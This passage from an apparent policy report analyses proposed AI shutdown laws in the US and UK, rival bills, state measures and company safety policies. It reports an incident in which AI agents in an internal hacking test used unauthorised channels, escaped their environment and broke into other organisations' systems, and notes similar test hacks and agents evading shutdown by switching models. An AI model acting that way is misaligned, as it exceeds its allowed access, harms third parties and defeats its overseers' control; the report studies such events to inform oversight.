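This is a weak protection, since the petition goes to the official who has just issued the order, and that official can reject it without giving a reason. The better remedy is review by the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which the company could seek within 60 days of the order. The bill doesn't require it to wait for the Secretary's answer first. But the bill sets no deadline for the court and no expiry date for the order. The June restrictions lasted nineteen days, and a court could easily take longer than that to decide a case involving a lot of classified evidence, so a company might win after its customers had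 gone elsewhere.

The Secretary would also have to report to Congress on the determination, the actions ordered and the company involved. The bill again sets no deadline, so a report sent a year later would comply. It does not require the Secretary to publish the report.

Finally, the bill exempts non-public information that companies submit from the federal Freedom of Information Act and from state and local disclosure laws. Some secrecy is easy to defend, since an incident report may describe a flaw that others could exploit. The exemption does not cover the Secretary's own order or reasoning, but an official could easily argue that the reasoning reveals what the company submitted. After a shutdown, the public might therefore never learn which of the bill's four forms of incident the Secretary had relied on.

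### Would the Hugging Face attack have qualified?

The text of Lieu and Moran's bill is date-stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. They introduced the bill two days after the disclosure, and most coverage presented it as a response. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* reported concerns that it was a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident". Given the date stamp, that criticism is unfair to the drafters. The early date may also explain why the bill fits the incident so badly.

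OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an internal test of hacking ability in which several models ran with reduced safeguards. The models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI used only internally, comparable in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the victims included a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud-computing company, and a user of another, unnamed service.

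OpenAI had an early chance to stop the evaluation. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity, and responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided that they did not need to end the evaluation.

The Act would apply only to covered entities, and OpenAI's commercial products would surely make it one. The text does not settle whether the Act would also cover the research model, which probably cost enough to count as covered technology but which OpenAI did not offer to anyone. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems that companies offer to third parties. However, the definition of the technology depends on computing cost alone, so a company that qualifies through one product might have to answer for all its large models.

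The bill also has an exclusion for testing. On the wording alone, OpenAI's lawyers would have the slightly better case for applying it to the attack. The exclusion covers red-teaming, which the bill defines as structured testing in a controlled environment, and "other structured testing", which it does not define. If red-teaming is the kind that takes place in a controlled environment, the other kinds may include tests in which control is poor or fails. The lawyers could also cite the company's first public account, which described an incident "during an internal evaluation". On the other side, one could argue that the attack was no longer part of a test once the agents entered systems that OpenAI had no permission to access, and Hugging Face's servers were certainly not a controlled environment.

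If the exclusion did not apply, the attack would probably count as a loss of control. OpenAI itself calls the models' actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks, and breaking out of an isolated environment looks a lot like subverting a safety restriction. Thierer, who objects to the bill, told Reason that by most accounts the system was "directed to do something, and then did it". That is true of the hacking in general, because the test prompted the models to find complex ways to break in.

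So the Secretary would have faced two serious legal doubts before issuing any order, and a practical obstacle, since it took days to establish whose agents they were. The reporting duty would not have helped much, because even if the 27 June alert had counted as a covered incident, OpenAI could have waited until 12 July to report it.

An exclusion for testing is reasonable because developers need to provoke bad behaviour in tests, and they would test less if doing so risked a federal shutdown order. But Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models also hacked other companies during cybersecurity tests, and the Act might not cover any of these incidents, even though Lieu cites them as a reason to pass it quickly. The drafters could fix this by excluding only conduct that stays within systems the tester owns or has permission to attack.

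Broadband Breakfast could raise the problem because the text is public. The White House's framework for reviewing advanced models may contain a similar gap, but outsiders cannot check whether it does.

### Objections and replies

Adam Thierer works on technology policy at the R Street Institute, a think tank sceptical of heavy regulation. He thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law quickly enough to deal with a cyber intrusion. The Hugging Face attack and the way agents work both support his view. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, points out in the Arizona Daily Star's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that the small program driving an agent can switch to a second company's model when the first stops working, and then to a Chinese one. An order to one company would not stop such an agent, but it could stop one that depends on a model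 only that company has, as was the case with OpenAI's research model.

Thierer also fears that companies would treat the federal requirement as a "false baseline of safety" and stop competing on safety once they met it. This does happen with regulation, but it is more a reason to write better standards than to have none. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, replies in effect that the current baseline is even lower, because no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models.

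On competition with China, Thierer points to commercial drones, blaming years of approvals and paperwork for America's weak industry. Lieu compares the bill to crash-testing cars. "We don't slow down how they build their models," he told CNBC; a company only needs to be able to shut down a finished model that turns out to be dangerous. I think Lieu is right about the duty to keep a switch, which should cost little for a company that hosts its own model. Anthropic took two models offline within hours in June without any such law. The power to issue orders could lose American companies business, because foreign customers may prefer a supplier whose models Washington cannot shut down within hours.

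The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) builds on this worry, proposing that officials be required to show, before restricting an American closed model, that the capability in question is not already available in open-weight or foreign systems. If it is available there, the restriction brings no security and pushes users towards models that no US authority can patch, monitor or switch off. This would have been a good test for the Fable 5 jailbreak, but it makes less sense for a system that is already out of control, because an agent attacking a power company needs to be stopped whether or not another model could do the same.

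Some critics think the switch itself would be dangerous. CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that mandatory switches would threaten critical infrastructure. It compares the switch to the American government's encryption chip of the 1990s, which had a built-in way for officials to decode messages. The comparison is strained, since officials would hold no key to the companies' systems. But an intruder who gained control of a company's switch could do a lot of damage, and the bill sets no security requirement for the switch.

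Thierer's most serious objection is that a mandatory kill switch over a communications technology would be "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused", and he sees a threat to free speech. According to Reason, legislators abandoned a proposed "internet kill switch" in 2010 partly because of this concern. Lieu answers that the government needs clear authority and a clear process, which is a fairly good answer given that the June order rested on no published criterion. But the Act would add a power with rules without removing the existing power that lacks them, so a Secretary who could not prove a covered incident could still ask Commerce to write another letter.

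In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that legislators want kill switches while leaving it "dangerously unclear" who can use them, what they shut off and when their use is justified. This complaint is partly right about the Kill Switch Act. The bill names the person who decides, but it is vaguer about what that person may shut off. The order "may include" the four listed actions, so it might include others, and "shut down" is undefined even though the text distinguishes it from stopping a model's output. The bill is weakest on when a shutdown is justified, because three of the four forms of incident require no harm. The sponsors would presumably say that agency rules can fill in the detail. Rules can do that for the technical measures, but the bill gives CISA no power to redefine what counts as an incident.

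### Rival federal proposals

After losing two models for nineteen days, Anthropic drafted its own bill and shared it with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a much higher bar for blocking a model. The government could do so only to prevent a foreseeable, near-term disaster that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No federal agency except the Commerce Department could act to suspend a model, and the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt it.

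The two bills differ on almost every important choice. Lieu and Moran would let an official act alone, but only after an incident, while Anthropic would allow action before an incident if a judge agreed first. Anthropic's version protects better against a personal feud and avoids the problem of overlapping powers. Its thresholds are also very convenient for developers, since according to Baker Botts, none of the incidents that leading laboratories have disclosed caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. A judge could still halt a model that had done no damage, because the draft covers future risks, but the government would have to prove a forecast of harm and do so quickly.

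Three other proposals would give the power to the Commerce Department, as part of a wider system of testing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company can release an advanced model, so officials could stop a model by withholding approval. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, but it would also let the government block dangerous models.

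The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three, in their view. It is still a discussion draft, from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. This would address the gap exposed by the Hugging Face attack, in which an internal model escaped. The Commerce Secretary could also issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as the draft became law, whereas most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim criticises the delay because AI is advancing so quickly. The delay also creates a legal problem, since during those 18 months the Secretary could probably halt models before the safety standards for judging them were in force.

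None of these proposals is close to enactment. Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act passed before the new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027. If it is not, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it, which should be easier for Lieu now that House Democrats have elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, has also spoken in favour of requiring a switch.

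That is enough to pass a bill in the House but not to overcome determined opposition in the Senate or from the president. Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that a bill needs 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, and 67 in the Senate and 290 in the House to override a presidential veto. Even if every Democrat voted to override, supporters would need eleven Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin sees some signs that kill switches could attract majorities of that size, though he is less sure of this than of support for tighter export controls. Some Senate Republicans remain opposed.

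### California and other states

In 2024, before Congress took up the idea, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required AI companies to build in kill switches. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The following year the state adopted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by a Carnegie Endowment team including Ziosi, argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

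On 18 September 2026, two years after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed an executive order creating a panel of experts to draft an AI safety guide and to consider a kill switch for advanced systems and ways to implement one. According to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026), he blamed the federal government's "abject failure" to create meaningful oversight. The order only commissions advice, and forcing private companies to install a switch would almost certainly take a new statute, and so another debate in the legislature that passed SB 1047.

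Congress could still end that debate by overriding state law. The Kill Switch Act would do so only on the disclosure of what companies submit, and Lieu has said he would reject a bill that barred states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

On 23 September, Oregon Governor Tina Kotek ordered the state to develop safeguards for the AI it buys, including independent safety reviews and consideration of a kill switch for certain systems. A state can require such safeguards in its contracts without new regulation of AI companies, and a company that objects can decline to sell. But these requirements protect people only from systems the state has bought.

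## The British proposal for last-resort shutdown powers

In 2026 a group of British MPs proposed a public shutdown power for AI, with a published trigger and a deadline for telling Parliament. The government rejected it. Ministers also added powers to the same bill, some of which could have a similar effect under looser conditions and with more secrecy.

Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, proposed the shutdown power as new clause 12 (NC12), an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill. The bill updates the 2018 NIS Regulations, which make operators of essential services protect their computer systems. Sobel worked on the amendment with a campaign group that wants stricter AI regulation, as ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* explains. Eleven other MPs sponsored it: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent.

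### What a minister could shut down, and when

UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would allow the Secretary of State to direct the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system "used or deployed" by one. A system counts as used or deployed if it is available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to operators of essential services.

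The minister could act only in an "AI security or operational emergency". This exists when the minister has reasonable grounds to believe three things at once:

1. One or more of the network and information systems that the bill protects have suffered a security or operational compromise.
2. An AI system used or deployed by a data centre caused the compromise or contributed to it.
3. The compromise poses a catastrophic risk.

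The clause treats a risk as catastrophic if it has a reasonable likelihood of causing or contributing to any of three outcomes: large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services; significant degradation of the country's national security, defence or intelligence capabilities; or severe, large-scale harm to human life. It gives no figures for deaths or damage, so a minister would have to judge during the emergency what counts as "large-scale".

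The third part makes the trigger much narrower than that of the American AI Kill Switch Act, which can apply when an AI system hides an action from its monitor. The second part is surprisingly wide, because the AI system need only have contributed to the compromise, "whether through autonomous or non-autonomous means". Suppose a criminal gang uses a popular chatbot to help write software that disables the computers of thirty hospitals. Nobody has lost control of the chatbot, and the gang could have used a different one, but the attack probably satisfies all three parts of the test. The minister could then switch the chatbot off for everyone.

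The trigger also does not cover superintelligent AI that is still in development, a case its supporters care about a great deal. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI, said the clause would help if the government believed that someone was developing superintelligent AI on British soil. But a model still in development is not available to the public or to essential services, so it is not "used or deployed", and there is no emergency until it has compromised a protected system. The clause mentions superintelligent AI only in a list of subjects for the government's regular reports. It gives superintelligence as an example of AI that could escape human oversight rather than defining it, although ControlAI says the clause could be the first to define it in law.

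The words "last-resort" also have no legal effect. The clause does not require the minister to try a milder measure first, to shut down as little as possible, or to weigh the harm that the shutdown would do. This omission is serious because the power covers whole data centres, and one building can hold the systems of many unrelated customers. Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat MP, told the Commons that about 55% of central government organisations keep over 60% of their systems in the cloud, mostly with two American providers. Closing the wrong site could cut off public services unconnected to the dangerous AI system.

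### Equipment, drills and restarting

The regulations would have to require data-centre operators to install the equipment needed to carry out a shutdown order, and to provide secure channels through which the minister could reach them. Operators would also have to run regular emergency exercises to check that they could receive an order safely and act on it.

Drills are the best part of the proposal. A drill can show whether the minister's office has the right telephone number, whether the operator can isolate one customer's machines, and which hospitals would lose their records if it cannot. It would not have helped anyone trace the Hugging Face attack sooner. The American bill requires a shutdown switch but does not require anyone to practise using it.

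A data centre could resume work only after "post-mortem processes", which include reporting the incident and taking steps to prevent another. This makes sense for the AI system that caused the emergency, but it could be disastrous for the data centre's other customers, because the clause sets no deadline for these processes and names nobody to decide when they are complete. The regulations could let unaffected customers restart first, but nothing obliges a minister to include such a rule.

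The enforcement provisions have gaps. The clause would make it an offence for an operator to fail to meet the requirements on equipment, communication, drills and restarting, but it sets no penalty and doesn't expressly make it an offence to refuse a shutdown order. If the minister reasonably believed that an operator had failed to meet those requirements or might be about to, the minister could close the premises, turn systems off, or take "any other action necessary to control the risk". An operator that had installed all the equipment and run every drill but then ignored a shutdown order could therefore argue that these powers did not apply to it. A minister could fix this by making obedience to an order one of the requirements.

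The phrase "any other action" seems wide enough to include irreversible interventions such as deleting a model's weights. Unlike the American bill, the clause imposes no duty to preserve weights or logs.

### Parliament and the courts

Within seven days of ordering a shutdown, the Secretary of State would have to lay a report before Parliament setting out the order and the reasons for it. The American bill sets no such deadline. The Secretary of State would also have to take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate on the report in each House as soon as practicable, but neither House would get a vote on whether the shutdown should continue.

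The seven-day report has no exception for national security. If an attacker had used a flaw that engineers had not yet repaired, a full account of the minister's reasons might help the next attacker. Under another clause proposed for the same bill, on threats from foreign powers, the government would publish what it safely could and send the rest to the Intelligence and Security Committee, the parliamentarians who oversee the intelligence agencies. A similar provision would have made Sobel's clause harder to object to.

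The clause would let an operator apply to the High Court over the minister's use of the enforcement powers, but not over the original shutdown order. After using those powers to close premises or turn systems off, the minister would have to give the operator written notice and reasons, and tell it of its right to apply. The court could then confirm, vary or cancel the requirements, add new ones or order compensation. An operator that obeyed the shutdown order would have to rely on judicial review, in which a court asks whether the minister acted lawfully and rationally, and usually not whether the decision was the best one. The text requires notice only of action already taken, although Computer Weekly reported that operators would get as much notice as possible of a proposed shutdown.

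The government would also have to report to Parliament every six months on the causes and potential causes of AI emergencies, including hostile states' use of AI and the ability of autonomous systems to carry out cyberattacks. The first report would be due within six months of the clause coming into force, even if no minister had used the power. Parliament could then regularly ask whether the trigger still suited the technology.

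### A power to create a power

If Parliament had passed NC12, a minister would still have had to write regulations before the Secretary of State could shut anything down. The clause provides only that regulations "may confer" the shutdown power, so no minister would have been obliged to write them. A government that disliked the idea could have accepted the amendment, published guidance and six-monthly reports, and never created the power.

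This delegated legislation would settle much of the important detail, including what equipment a data centre needs, how often it must hold drills, and what it must do before restarting. The clause does not specify how Parliament would examine the regulations, leaving this to the bill's general rules. MPs can usually approve or reject regulations of this kind but not amend them, so an MP who supported the drills but opposed the restarting rules would have to vote for or against both together.

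Sobel put the trigger, the definition of an emergency, in the clause itself, where a minister could not widen it by regulation. That seems right, because the definition determines when the government may do something drastic and so deserves a full debate. The technical standards for a switch will need frequent revision, so they seem better suited to regulations.

### From the Commons to the Lords

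MPs debated the amendment on 16 June, four days after the US government's order against Anthropic. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) has a transcript. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, cited the withdrawal of Fable 5 from foreigners as evidence that a foreign government's decision could disrupt Britain's digital plans. Several MPs brought up kill switches, mostly meaning ones that China might control. The chair of the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy mentioned hundreds of Chinese buses in Norway and Denmark that turned out to contain kill switches.

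Sobel began by arguing that Greater London is Europe's largest data-centre market and that having data centres in Britain allows the government to regulate them. Elsewhere he argued that superintelligent AI beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike" in the harm it caused. The first argument suits this clause better, because the clause would mainly deal with cyberattacks and would not apply to a superintelligent system until that system had compromised something.

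The Commons sent the bill to the Lords without the clause. According to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), MPs voted on three amendments at this stage. They voted 255 to 77 against requiring the government to publish a strategy on reliance on foreign technology, an issue that became relevant again when ministers explained their objection to the kill switch.

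In the Lords, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, and Baroness Kidron proposed a revised version, which appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). Sobel's version placed duties only on data-centre operators, who often rent out space and machines without controlling the software. The Lords version extends the duties to "AI providers", meaning anyone who makes an AI system available on a substantial scale. It also adds a penalty of up to two years in prison, which Sobel's version lacked.

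The revision partly fixes the problem with unreleased models. The AI system behind the emergency no longer has to be available to the public, as long as it operates from a data centre. An internal research model like the one in the Hugging Face attack could therefore trigger the power if it compromised a protected British system. But the minister could still order the shutdown of only a data centre or a system "deployed on a substantial scale". To stop an unreleased model, the minister would have to order the entire data centre shut down, even if the developer could stop the one program causing the trouble.

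The peers also renumbered the subsections without correcting all the cross-references. In the text of 21 August, the duty to give notice and explain the right to go to court refers to the subsection on prison sentences, which contains no shutdown powers. This clerical error is easy to correct once someone spots it, and anyone could spot it because the text was public.

Clement-Jones told the BBC that the power was a "vital safety net" and a "democratically accountable means" of halting a runaway system before it could compromise critical infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. "Democratically accountable" is fair, given the published trigger and the report within a week. But "before" is wrong, or at least optimistic, because the clause applies only once a protected system has been compromised. The minister might still prevent the worst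 of the damage, such as the collapse of a power grid after an intruder has entered its control system.

The Lords considered the bill in Grand Committee on 1 and 3 September, as UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records. A Grand Committee does not hold votes, so an amendment that the government opposes cannot pass there. Kidron had also proposed a more ambitious clause, which would have barred companies from offering certain AI products in Britain until the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, approved them. Companies would have had to show, among other things, that their products could not evade shutdown. That would be very hard to prove, and part of the rationale for a shutdown power is that nobody can do so yet.

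### Britain cannot simply turn AI off

By 11 September the government had rejected the kill switch. According to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), the government argued that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere or other countries developed the same systems.

Much of this is true. When the US government wanted Fable 5 offline, it could write to a company in San Francisco, but Britain has no comparable developer. A British order could stop copies of a model running in British data centres, but an attacker could rent servers in another country and continue. In the hospital example, switching off one chatbot would achieve very little, because the gang could open an account with another.

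The objection is much weaker when the dangerous system runs in Britain. If an agent in a London data centre is attacking the electricity network, shutting down its machines ends the attack, at least until someone starts the agent elsewhere. Even a delay of several hours could let engineers isolate the grid's control systems. Miotti's version of this reply is that Britain is not truly sovereign on AI if it "can't pull the plug" on threats on its own soil. Whatever one thinks about sovereignty, a partial power would be useful in the cases it covers. The government's argument shows that the power would often fail, which is a reason to have other defences as well.

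Some in the industry reacted similarly. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports that they welcomed efforts to protect national security and called for British firms to rely less on foreign technology. The government could not easily take up that call, because the Commons had just voted down a compulsory strategy on the subject.

In February, when MPs tried to add AI to the bill's rules on reporting incidents, the minister replied that the bill was "technology-agnostic" and that the government dealt with AI risks "primarily at the point of use" (TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*). On this view, a minister should make sure that a hospital is secure, whichever model attacks it. That is a sensible priority in an ordinary year, but it does not help much once an attack has succeeded, which is the only time anyone could use Sobel's power.

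A shutdown power might also make foreign developers more reluctant to offer their models in Britain, which depends on them. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research finding that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. However, a power limited to catastrophes would probably not worry developers much, since it would not affect their normal business.

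### The direction powers that ministers wanted

While ministers argued that a kill switch would achieve little, they were asking Parliament for broad powers to tell organisations what to do with their computer systems. Clause 43 lets the Secretary of State give directions to a regulated organisation when a risk to national security arises in connection with its network and information systems. In late August the government proposed extending this clause and adding "vendor-related directions", which concern the suppliers an organisation uses. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* counts these proposals among 64 government amendments and says the wider changes give more power to the executive than to those who scrutinise it.

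UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) describes how vendor-related directions would work. The minister could issue a direction only if they considered it necessary and proportionate, and considered that an organisation's use of another company's goods or services creates, or could create, a risk to national security. The direction could prohibit the organisation from using the product, or require it to remove, disable or modify it, whether or not the supplier is in Britain.

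These powers are hard to reconcile with the government's argument against the kill switch. Banning a foreign supplier in Britain does not stop it operating elsewhere, but ministers clearly think such a ban can be worthwhile. They could answer that the purposes differ, because removing a dangerous product from a power station protects the station even if other countries keep using the product. The same is true of removing a compromised AI system from a hospital that depends on it.

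The secrecy rules give the minister much more latitude than Sobel's clause would have. On national-security grounds, the minister can leave some or all of the reasons out of a vendor-related direction and can skip consulting the organisation and the supplier. The minister can also forbid the organisation to disclose that the direction exists, if the minister considers this necessary and proportionate in the interests of national security.

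By default, the minister must publish a notice as soon as practicable. The notice must name the organisation that received the direction and summarise the direction's effect and the reasons for it, but it can omit anything that would harm national security or might unreasonably damage someone's commercial interests. An annual report to Parliament must give the number of directions issued, varied and revoked, and the kinds of services that the recipients provide. It need not name the suppliers or give any reasons. Viscount Camrose and two other peers wanted the report to identify the directions that came from a compulsory referral scheme and explain why the minister gave them. Under that scheme, organisations would have to submit certain purchases to ministers for a decision.

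Ministers would list the organisations that can receive a direction, or describe them by type, in regulations that both Houses of Parliament must normally approve in advance. In an urgent case the minister could make the regulations first, but they would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approved them. The 28 days exclude any time when Parliament is dissolved or prorogued (closed between sessions) or when either House adjourns for more than four days, so regulations made at the start of the summer recess could last into the autumn without a vote.

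Parliament would vote only on the list of possible recipients, not on the direction itself. If the regulations lapsed, anything the minister had already done under them would remain valid, presumably including a direction to switch something off. Under NC12, Parliament would not have voted on the order either, but it would have known within a week what the order was and why the minister gave it.

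There was some confusion over what Parliament would see under clause 43. In February the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked whether some part of Parliament could scrutinise even directions that the government had redacted for security reasons, and the minister said "Yes". Nine days later the minister wrote in a letter that the government would by default lay copies of directions in Parliament, but that this would not always be possible for national-security reasons. TheyWorkForYou's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records Spencer's complaint that the letter said "something slightly different".

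### Could clause 43 support a shutdown?

The bill's wording probably allows the minister to order a shutdown in some cases. A direction can cover how an organisation manages its network and information systems, and switching a system off is one way of managing it. Data centres above a certain size come within the regulations that the bill amends. If an AI system in one of them threatened national security, the minister could plausibly direct the operator to disconnect it. The minister could also use a vendor-related direction to order a power company to stop using an AI service.

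The powers would be harder to apply to the AI company itself. Kidron proposed adding AI products to the bill's definition of digital services to find out whether the definition already covered chatbots. But the government's amendments would let a minister name anyone who provides essential goods or services, and in an emergency the minister could do so before Parliament approved. An AI company whose model helped to run hospitals might well qualify.

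A minister who tried this would have none of the preparation that NC12 demands. The bill's direction powers do not require a data centre to have a shutdown switch or rehearse using it, so a company could receive a lawful order and have no safe way to obey it. The powers also require a risk to national security. Large-scale harm to human life, which NC12 lists separately, would often meet that condition, but a court might hesitate to say the same of a lethal accident with no hostile actor. In such a case ministers might prefer the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, Britain's general emergency law.

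In other respects the direction powers are much easier to use. They require no catastrophe, and for a vendor-related direction a risk that "could arise" is enough. Under NC12 the minister must have reasonable grounds for a belief, and a court can test those grounds against the evidence. A vendor-related direction depends on what the minister "considers", and British judges usually allow ministers a lot of freedom on national security.

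The government rejected NC12, a power with a specific trigger and a seven-day report, but kept a more general power that may still allow it to shut down an AI system, possibly without the public hearing about it. This resembles the American position in June, when a broad statute allowed a drastic order that no published criterion governed. The British powers do at least require vendor-related directions to be necessary and proportionate, and Parliament debated the powers before anyone could use them.

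### What two Lords committees recommended

Two House of Lords committees examined the bill in July. The Constitution Committee wanted a better right of appeal. In response, Clement-Jones proposed letting organisations appeal against a penalty, or a formal finding that they had broken the rules, to the Upper Tribunal, a senior court for disputes with public bodies. The tribunal would decide the case on its merits and could substitute its own decision. The organisation would not have to pay the penalty in the meantime. Part of the hearing could be held in secret to protect national-security material.

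This appeal would be an improvement on judicial review, but it would come late for an organisation facing a shutdown. The organisation could appeal only against the finding that it had disobeyed a direction or the penalty for doing so. To have a tribunal consider the merits, it would therefore have to defy the minister first and risk the penalty, which few hospitals or data centres would do in an emergency.

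The Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee examines how much law-making power a bill gives ministers. Its recommendations concerned two powers that would let the Secretary of State amend the Act itself by regulation. One would let the minister change the requirements for consulting on a code of practice and putting it before Parliament. The other would let the minister change what the government's periodic reports on the legislation must cover. Clement-Jones proposed amendments to remove both powers.

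Neither power deals directly with AI, but the committee's concern applies to any shutdown rule that starts out in public law. If a minister can later rewrite the provisions on scrutiny, the safeguards Parliament debated may no longer be in force when someone uses the power. NC12 avoided this by putting its seven-day deadline in the clause itself.

Both committees had reported before the government proposed vendor-related directions. Peers received a supplementary memorandum justifying the new powers on 25 August, a week before Grand Committee began. The bill had been in Parliament since November 2025, so the government introduced the direction powers most important for an AI shutdown after most of the scrutiny was over. Even Clement-Jones accepted that some secrecy was necessary. His amendment would have required at least eight weeks of public consultation before a direction to a whole class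 of organisations, but it exempted national-security directions to a single named organisation.

### The October clause and the bill's present stage

The government's position on AI then changed quickly. On 12 October it said it would explore strengthening the bill against AI risks and look at how to report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). A week later it proposed a clause on AI cyber incidents, with detailed rules to follow in secondary legislation after it consults industry (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*).

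Accounts of the clause differ. Smith describes very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require developers to test their models, with sanctions for refusal. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and thinks it does not go far enough. Smith is arguing against regulation and Miller's company monitors AI agents, so Smith has a reason to emphasise the clause's breadth and Miller its limits. Both describe a power to find out what AI systems do, and neither describes a new power to shut one down.

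The clause also undermines the reason ministers had given five weeks earlier. If Britain can inspect and penalise a developer in California, foreign AI is not entirely beyond the reach of British law. Enforcement would still be difficult, and a company could withdraw its model from Britain, but the same is true of any order to a foreign company.

Smith complains that the government introduced its clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving one Monday as the only real chance to examine it. The rejected shutdown clause, by contrast, had been on Parliament's website since at least 3 June, and both Houses had been able to consider it. MPs did get another chance to examine the government's AI clause, because by the end of November the bill was back in the Commons with the clause in it, at a stage that normally comes shortly before a bill becomes law. Onwurah asked the minister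 for an example of an incident the clause would cover, and he said he might have to write to her.

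## Company policies on shutting down or pausing AI models

Neither Britain nor the United States has passed a shutdown law of the kind Sobel and Lieu proposed, so AI companies still make most decisions about stopping their models. The leading developers do this under their frontier safety policies, which are internal doctrine even though the companies publish them.

### Triggers, decisions and what has to wait

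Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons, and the higher one if it can replace the rare experts needed to invent new ones. The third threshold covers models that people rely on so heavily that sabotage by those models could make a later global catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers automated research, which Anthropic currently assesses only for AI development. It is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

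Crossing a threshold does not automatically trigger a pause or shutdown. Every three to six months Anthropic must publish a Risk Report explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the models. If their case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside Anthropic's management. The two officers also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Trust.

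OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets firmer conditions on development and deployment. A model reaches "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI does not deploy such a model until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk. At "Critical" capability, where a model could open up new routes to severe harm, safeguards must also be in place during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee these decisions, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

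Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) also starts from levels of capability that could cause severe harm without further safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists Google DeepMind among eight companies with conditions for halting development. It is less clear how outsiders would hold the company to those conditions. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new governance section thin and objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement. Google DeepMind has issued four versions of the framework since May 2024 and published the latest without a press release.

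OpenAI's higher threshold was first tested in the summer of 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed this on 1 September. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* reported that OpenAI had also paused much of its model development for two weeks and restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

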